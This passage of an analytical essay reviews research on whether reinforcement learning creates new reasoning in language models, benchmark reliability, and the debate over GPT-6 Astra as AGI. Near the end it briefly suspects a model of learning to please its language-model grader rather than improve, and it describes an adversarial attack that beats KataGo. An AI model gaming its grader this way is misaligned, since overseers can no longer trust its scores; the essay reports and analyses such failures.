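In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, written with Claude Code's help, Naskręcki divides the official solution into seven steps. All 11 attempts found at least part of the first two steps. Only the successful attempt fully found the last, a symmetry that simplifies the final calculation. Together, the ten failed attempts found four steps completely and the other three in part, so most steps were much more common than a complete solution. But all 11 attempts came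 from the trained model, so they cannot show what training added without attempts by its base model for comparison.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using models whose base versions are public. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models on programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

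In a longer experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate of a single attempt, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points. The fall after 150 steps is too small to distinguish from chance. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms. With 256 attempts, three of the six trained models solved slightly more of these problems than the base model did, and all six solved slightly more on the easier MATH500. The claim that base models consistently do better is therefore too strong.

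The claim that training seldom enabled the model to solve new problems is better supported. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the base model could solve, and solved one that the base model could not.

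Zhou (2026) explains in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* how training can lose a solution. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But most training groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, updates from other problems make its answers less varied, and the rare solution can disappear. Zhou tested a remedy that keeps the model close to its base version on problems where the base model failed all eight attempts. Compared with ordinary training, this preserved more of the rare solutions and raised the success rate of single attempts.

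### Were the base models guessing?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, on which a base model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts.

Guessing cannot explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems. The model had solved 25 very hard questions from GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess and one unclear case, at least one solution was sound for five of the remaining six problems. The base models also caught up in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and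 a lucky guess is very unlikely.

But the hand checks were few and perhaps lenient. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions as examples of the base model's correct reasoning, and one of them contains two mistakes that cancel. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Subtracting the second result from the first gives the right number, 1,119. The model used the correct equation, so it wasn't guessing, but a strict marker would not have accepted the solution.

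In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

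This is good evidence against Yue and colleagues' broader conclusion if the judge was reliable. The judge was another language model, with 8 billion parameters, and its verdicts were sometimes inconsistent. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes, however, that rewarding correct final answers is not enough to ensure that the reasoning behind them improves.

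Dragoi and colleagues suggest counting only the problems that a model solves in a minimum share of its attempts. On five kinds of mathematics task that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 15% of problems at least one time in five, but only 1% at least four times in five. The best of the trained models solved 34% and 23% at the same thresholds. Training made the models more reliable. But a base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts already has a solution to it, so measuring reliability cannot show whether training created a solution or selected an existing one.

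### Tasks the base model never solved

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training was too short. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained for much longer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL went beyond the base model on puzzles where the base model did poorly, but Wen and colleagues report that ProRL also had losses in pass@k. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that success with many attempts fell sharply for the first 160 steps, then rose slowly together with pass@1. Yue and colleagues saw no such recovery in 450 steps, so length alone does not explain the difference.

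Sun and colleagues looked for tasks that a base model could not do at all. They invented a programming language for a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, so no model could have seen it in its training data. On one family of 100 test puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle. Ordinary reinforcement learning got nowhere, because no attempt ever earned a reward. The researchers then changed the training:

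1. For about 100 steps, they rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. The model improved, but almost none of its programs passed every test.
2. They then rewarded only programs that passed all the tests. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% did.
3. The success rate then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

Given the 12,800 failures, the base model's average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Training therefore did more than increase the frequency of a solution the model had already been seen to produce. This depended on the partial scores, and the same method failed completely on a harder family of puzzles. In another test, with simulated bouncing balls, a trained model could combine skills it had learned separately, but it scored near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution.

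Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer an explanation of how training can do this. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With 128 attempts, the model before training would probably fail every time, and the problem would look impossible for it. With 1,000 attempts, it would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. To test the idea, they trained models only on single operations in made-up systems of algebra, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Success on the long problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps. They conclude that training creates new capabilities by selecting better steps, so both sides of the dispute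 can cite the result in their favor.

More attempts do not make every problem solvable in practice. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Each doubling of the runs added less than the one before. Most of the answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses played little part. Another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no solution.

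A stronger "teacher" model can supply solutions that the base model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used far fewer such solutions. In each of three rounds, they showed the model teacher-written solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Some of what the models learned came from the teacher, so the gain does not show that reinforcement learning alone can create solutions.

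### How many successes does training need?

The clearest answer so far comes from very small models. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues trained models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew exactly how likely each action was before reinforcement learning. In the games, a key usually opens a chest. If it fails twice, the lock has probably changed, and the player should try another tool, such as a hammer. The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch.

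When the switch was common enough, reinforcement learning made the models use it at the right moments. When it appeared in only one of 232 such decisions, no run learned it, and training made it even rarer. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it. Whether a run learned the switch depended on how many groups of attempts could be expected to include at least one win from it. A run had a 10% chance of learning it with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80.

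In nearly every run, the models learned to switch to the alternative tool on all nine test obstacles or on none. In one run, they never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet their probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. Training had reinforced a general habit of switching, which extended to an obstacle where switching had never been rewarded.

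These results suggest that training can select a solution the model already had or discover a new one, depending on the amount of practice and the starting probabilities. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on an ordinary language model, because the one they tried did not play whole games reliably.

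### Other starting points

AlphaZero began with random settings, so it had no human strategies to select from. A random player could in principle play any legal game, but with 30 legal moves at each turn, it would play a particular sequence of 40 moves about once in 10<sup>59</sup> games, so it would be meaningless to say that it already had the strategy. Self-play also gives even a beginner some wins to learn from. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible actions than AlphaZero and relies on its earlier training to produce anything sensible. That training also keeps it close to familiar kinds of answer.

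Evolutionary search creates each candidate by varying an earlier success, so its starting point changes as the search proceeds. AlphaEvolve did worse at matrix multiplication when its language model always had to start from the original program. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the better results came from accumulating changes. The model could already propose each individual change, but it might be practically impossible for it to write the finished program in one attempt.

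A model that runs code can also learn new facts during an attempt. In Naskręcki's analysis, the six attempts that submitted code scored an average of 4 out of 7, and the other five scored 1. Writing code may have helped, or attempts that were already going well may have been more likely to get as far as writing it. Web search can provide even more information. ChatGPT Agent, the only model with a search tool in Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, solved 14 problems that no other model had. Even when a model uses tools, reinforcement learning may mostly select solutions the model already had. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the success of small models that use code mainly when they had few attempts.

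### What each answer implies about novelty

If training selected a solution, the base model could already have produced it, and it is surprising partly because nobody had sampled enough attempts or recognised the right one. The solution can still be new to mathematics, because a language model can write a proof that no one has written before. If a proof appears once in 1,000 attempts, researchers could use a proof checker such as Lean to find it without further training; otherwise they would have to pick it out from 999 failures themselves. More training of this kind would let researchers find such solutions in fewer attempts, but would add few that the base model could not already produce.

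If training created the solution, the base model would not have found it in any realistic number of attempts, and further training might produce solutions that are out of reach today. To show that training created it, researchers need many failed attempts by the base model and must rule out that a teacher, a tool or a document supplied the idea.

For the most famous results, no record of the base model's attempts is public. OpenAI says its model disproved the unit distance conjecture in half of its repeated attempts, so the solution was common after training. Without the base model's record, nobody outside the company can tell whether the solution was rare or absent before training.

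## What do surprising solutions show about general capability?

A program can solve a hard task in a way nobody foresaw without being generally capable. AlphaGo, for example, found move 37 but could only play Go. In a person, such a solution would reasonably suggest general capability, because somebody who can prove a new theorem can nearly always also read a contract or learn a card game.

How much a surprising solution should change our minds depends on how often narrow systems produce one too:

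odds of generality afterwards = odds before × P(surprise | general) / P(surprise | narrow)

Researchers who work with narrow searches describe surprises as common. If they are right, a surprise alone is weak evidence that a system is general. Suppose we give a system a 10% chance of being general, and that general systems surprise their makers in a third of projects and narrow ones in a quarter. A surprise then raises the 10% to only 13%. Success on an unrelated task nobody prepared the system for would be stronger evidence. If general systems succeed at such a task 80% of the time and narrow ones 2% of the time, success raises the 10% to 82%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

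### Four conditions

The inference becomes much stronger if four things hold:

1. The solution was not already available, for example in a published paper.
2. Nobody built or tuned the system for the task.
3. People did not supply the key step.
4. The same system also does well on unrelated tasks.

Only success on unrelated tasks is direct evidence of generality. The other conditions make sure that the achievement belongs to the system.

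| | Evolved satellite antenna | AlphaGo's move 37 | AlphaEvolve | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solution not already available** | Yes | Probably | Often, though a similar 48-multiplication scheme existed | Yes for private games, harder to check in mathematics |
| **Not built or tuned for the task** | No | No | Partly, as each problem needs its own scoring rule | Partly, depending on the task |
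| **Key step not supplied by people** | No, engineers chose the single arm | Yes | Varies, as some runs depended on an expert's hint | Yes in games, unclear in mathematics |
| **Does well on unrelated tasks** | No | No | Only where a program can score the answer | Yes, but unevenly |

One of Astra's mathematical results shows why the table's last column needs qualifications. For over a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra "helped establish" one of 186. The company published the proof and a shortened record of the model's reasoning, but "helped" does not make clear who had the main idea.

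Tuning is also a matter of degree. OpenAI gave Astra targeted training for professional environments, so its scores on office work are weaker evidence of generality than its scores on games it had never seen. People can tune the harness instead of the model. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness Nvidia built, after officially scoring 30.2%.

### Superhuman programs with blind spots

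Doing well on the normal version of a task does not guarantee success on even a slightly different version. In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious tested agents trained by reinforcement learning on Breakout. The agents played well on the usual screen but did far worse when the researchers added a wall in the middle or moved the paddle a little higher, a change a human player would hardly notice.

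KataGo, an open-source Go program based on AlphaZero's methods, plays much better than any human. In a 2023 paper, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

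Self-play can explain the weakness. Both copies of the program have the same blind spot, so neither exploits it, and training doesn't correct it.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly by using other versions of the ring.

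People have blind spots too, so one exploitable weakness does not prove that a system lacks general capability. But a human professional who lost this way would probably watch for rings in the next game, while KataGo's parameters stay the same between games. Its results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness.

### Do scores on different tests rise together?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across many public models. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had examined 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The two results are compatible because distinct abilities can still be correlated across models.

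A model with one common factor looks like this:

score of model *i* on test *j* = average<sub>j</sub> + λ<sub>j</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub> + remainder<sub>ij</sub>

Here *g*<sub>i</sub> is the model's position on the common factor, and λ<sub>j</sub> is how strongly test *j* depends on that factor. If the scores are standardised and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs, so two tests with λ = 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81.

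The factor describes differences between models, so it does not show that any model has a single general ability. Three companies could each train a model on ten skills separately, with the first company spending one month on each skill, the second two months and the third three. The scores would correlate strongly across all ten tests even if practice on one skill did not improve the others. Real companies with more computing power also tend to have more data and to train for the same well-known benchmarks.

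Testing a model on a skill it wasn't trained on gives better evidence of general capability than a surprising solution does. The Absolute Zero model got better at mathematics by practising only on small programming problems, but the hide-and-seek agents gained little on most new tests. Skills can therefore transfer, but researchers have to measure this case by case.

The correlations are also less useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI's launch table gives FrontierMath scores for five: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Across these models, FrontierMath scores correlate at only about 0.3 with scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex computer work, and at about −0.1 with scores on DeepSWE, a programming test. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but weak correlations are to be expected in this group because all five are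 high on the common factor and differ mostly in specific skills.

### One model on many tasks

The table compares Astra with Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. The ARC-AGI-3 figures are for the standard harness, and the others are from OpenAI's launch table.

| Task | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Complex computer work | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% |
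| Scientific research workflows | Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Games without instructions | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Transcribing printed music | OpenScore String Quartets | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Multi-step office workflows | AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Health questions from professionals | HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Life sciences | LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

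Current models can attempt a range of these tasks, while an antenna-design program or a Go program could attempt at most one. This breadth is the strongest evidence that current models are general in a way earlier systems were not. But the improvements are uneven, ranging from 55 percentage points on the games to less than half a point in the life sciences.

*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a similar mixture of gains and losses. Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol on Humanity's Last Exam but 2 or 3 points lower on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Two tests of office work use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Astra's rating was about 80 points higher than Sol's on one and about 80 points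 lower on the other. By the usual Elo formula, evaluators would prefer Astra's work to Sol's in about 61% of comparisons on the first test and 39% on the second.

OpenAI's own table includes the same index, with 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes these findings as contradicting OpenAI's results. Astra can appear to be a large improvement or almost none, depending on which tests go into the average.

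### What does a test score measure?

Esposito and Zhang write a benchmark score *s* as

*s* = *q* + ξ + ε/*B*

where *q* is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias, ε is random noise and *B* measures how well the questions separate the models. Better questions increase *B* and shrink the noise, but the bias stays. It can come from contamination, for example, or from training aimed at a test's format.

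OpenAI checked for this kind of bias in cybersecurity. In ExploitBench, models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and their training data may describe older flaws. The company therefore made a second version with flaws from the previous three months.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBench** | 78.5% | 100% |
| **Version with recent flaws** | 5.5% | 39.0% |

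Both models did much worse on the recent flaws. Some of the drop may be due to harder tasks or different scoring rather than memory, so the table does not show how large the bias was. But Astra still did better, which suggests that its improvement is real, though the perfect score exaggerates it.

Artificial Analysis found no sign that many models had memorised the public questions in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a correlation of 0.991 between 86 models' results on the public and private questions, with the average score 0.2 points lower on the public ones. Widespread memorisation should have made the public score higher.

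Two tests can also measure different abilities even if both could be described as tests of "long-context performance". Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8% on OpenAI's test of finding items in very long texts, but Astra did slightly worse than Sol on Artificial Analysis' test of reasoning over long documents.

Companies also choose which runs to report. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. If six levels are equally good and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the six will on average be about 1.3 points too high. Several outlets noticed that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize recorded 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at "high" effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the better run.

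Other changes are harder to explain. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compares saved copies of the launch page. Sol's score on the recent software flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers cannot use. Some of the edits raised competitors' scores. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what they changed. The revisions are a good reason to distrust differences of a few points, but they are too small to account for Astra's largest gains.

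### Models that guess

On an ordinary test, a model that is 25% sure of an answer can expect a quarter of a point for guessing and nothing for saying it does not know. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the AA-Omniscience benchmark deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so the same guess would lose half a point on average. The benchmark began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software.

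Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. Suppose each model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and gave no partial answers. Of the other 40, Sol would get about 37 wrong and respond "I don't know" to three, while Astra would get about 20 wrong and respond "I don't know" to 20. Both models would score 60% on an ordinary test, but only Astra would be close to usable for someone who could not check the answers.

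Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of just 4%, although it scored below Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with either harness. The comparison is approximate because Argon's figure comes from a newer version of the knowledge test, which dropped some questions that had become too easy. But models had answered most of those questions correctly, and the formula excludes correct answers. A model's tendency to decline questions it can't answer correctly therefore seems to vary separately from its skill at unfamiliar games. A low rate doesn't prove knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

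OpenAI's table lists a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. The company says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches those figures. OpenAI's benchmark therefore probably tests what a model claims about itself, whereas AA-Omniscience tests facts about the world. Reuel and Hardy complained that OpenAI's documentation did not even give the number of test items.

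### From tests to ordinary work

A randomised trial can measure whether a model's skills help people with real work. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models they used, could fix more than 60% of the faults in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

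METR published results from a second trial in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new participants about 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. Many programmers had begun to withhold tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. METR concluded that it had to change the trial's design.

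Both trials are older than Astra, so they cannot show how much current models help. But they show that a high benchmark score and a user's impression can be misleading. Participants in the first trial worked on familiar code with high standards, where a model saves them less time than it would save a newcomer.

Reports from users of the newest models are less rigorous. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, just after the model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. Several users praised it for hard mathematical problems, and one said it had finished a project after two months of work with another model. At the 30-person company Every, nobody who tried it switched back to it. The team found it worse at writing and said it stopped too early when building complete programs. Mowshowitz concludes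 that the model is very intelligent but often fails to work out what its user wants. People with strong opinions are more likely to post them, so the collection is not evidence of how common such failures are. It is consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that require judgement.

### Is success limited to what is cheap to check?

Nearly all the successes in circuits, games, algorithms and mathematics came from tasks where a program could check the result or an expert could check a finished proof. One reason is that reinforcement learning and search systems such as AlphaEvolve have to score huge numbers of attempts.

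Astra's improvements over Sol fit the pattern. It gained 21 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 42 on Terminal-Bench Science and 23 on AutomationBench, all of which check results automatically. It gained only 3 on HealthBench Professional, where a language model grades answers against criteria written by doctors, and 6 on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, which measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the pattern doesn't prove that automatic checking caused the larger gains.

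A task can be hard even when its results are easy to check. Astra still fails most of AutomationBench, even though a program can score every objective. The pattern also partly reflects what researchers can measure. If models wrote much better essays this year than last, no tool could verify the improvement the way Lean verifies a proof.

When another language model grades the answers, a high score may mean only that the system has learned to produce answers that the grader favors. Mowshowitz suspects this of GPT-6.2 Astra. The health test has the same weakness in principle, so Astra's small gain there is less certain than its larger gains elsewhere.

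### The dispute over an "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a 3 September 2026 press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials.

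Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The term once had legal force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but no longer did. Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term".

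Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The case for Brockman's view is that Astra can work towards a goal for a long time, in many kinds of software, without a person directing each step.

But the Charter's definition requires a comparison with people across most kinds of paid work, and OpenAI's launch table doesn't include one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the table has no score for GDPval, one of the company's own tests of economic work, which covers 44 occupations. Astra fell by about 80 Elo points on Artificial Analysis' version of that test.

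ARC Prize praised Astra's progress but declined to call it AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's result, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can learn, so success in one format of game leaves almost every other skill untested. Failure at a single skill that people learn easily would be enough to show that a system is not AGI.

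Live Science went too far in its criticism of the ARC-AGI-3 score when it called the Provider Adapter inaccessible to rival developers. The adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, according to TNW, and Gemini 4 Argon later scored 97.5% with Google's equivalent.

The two sides therefore disagree more about what the term requires than about what Astra did. By the Charter's standard, the most useful new evidence would be a controlled comparison of Astra with skilled workers in many occupations that counts the time people spend correcting Astra's output. By ARC Prize's standard, researchers would need more tests of unfamiliar skills, with less predictable rules and goals than those in its games.
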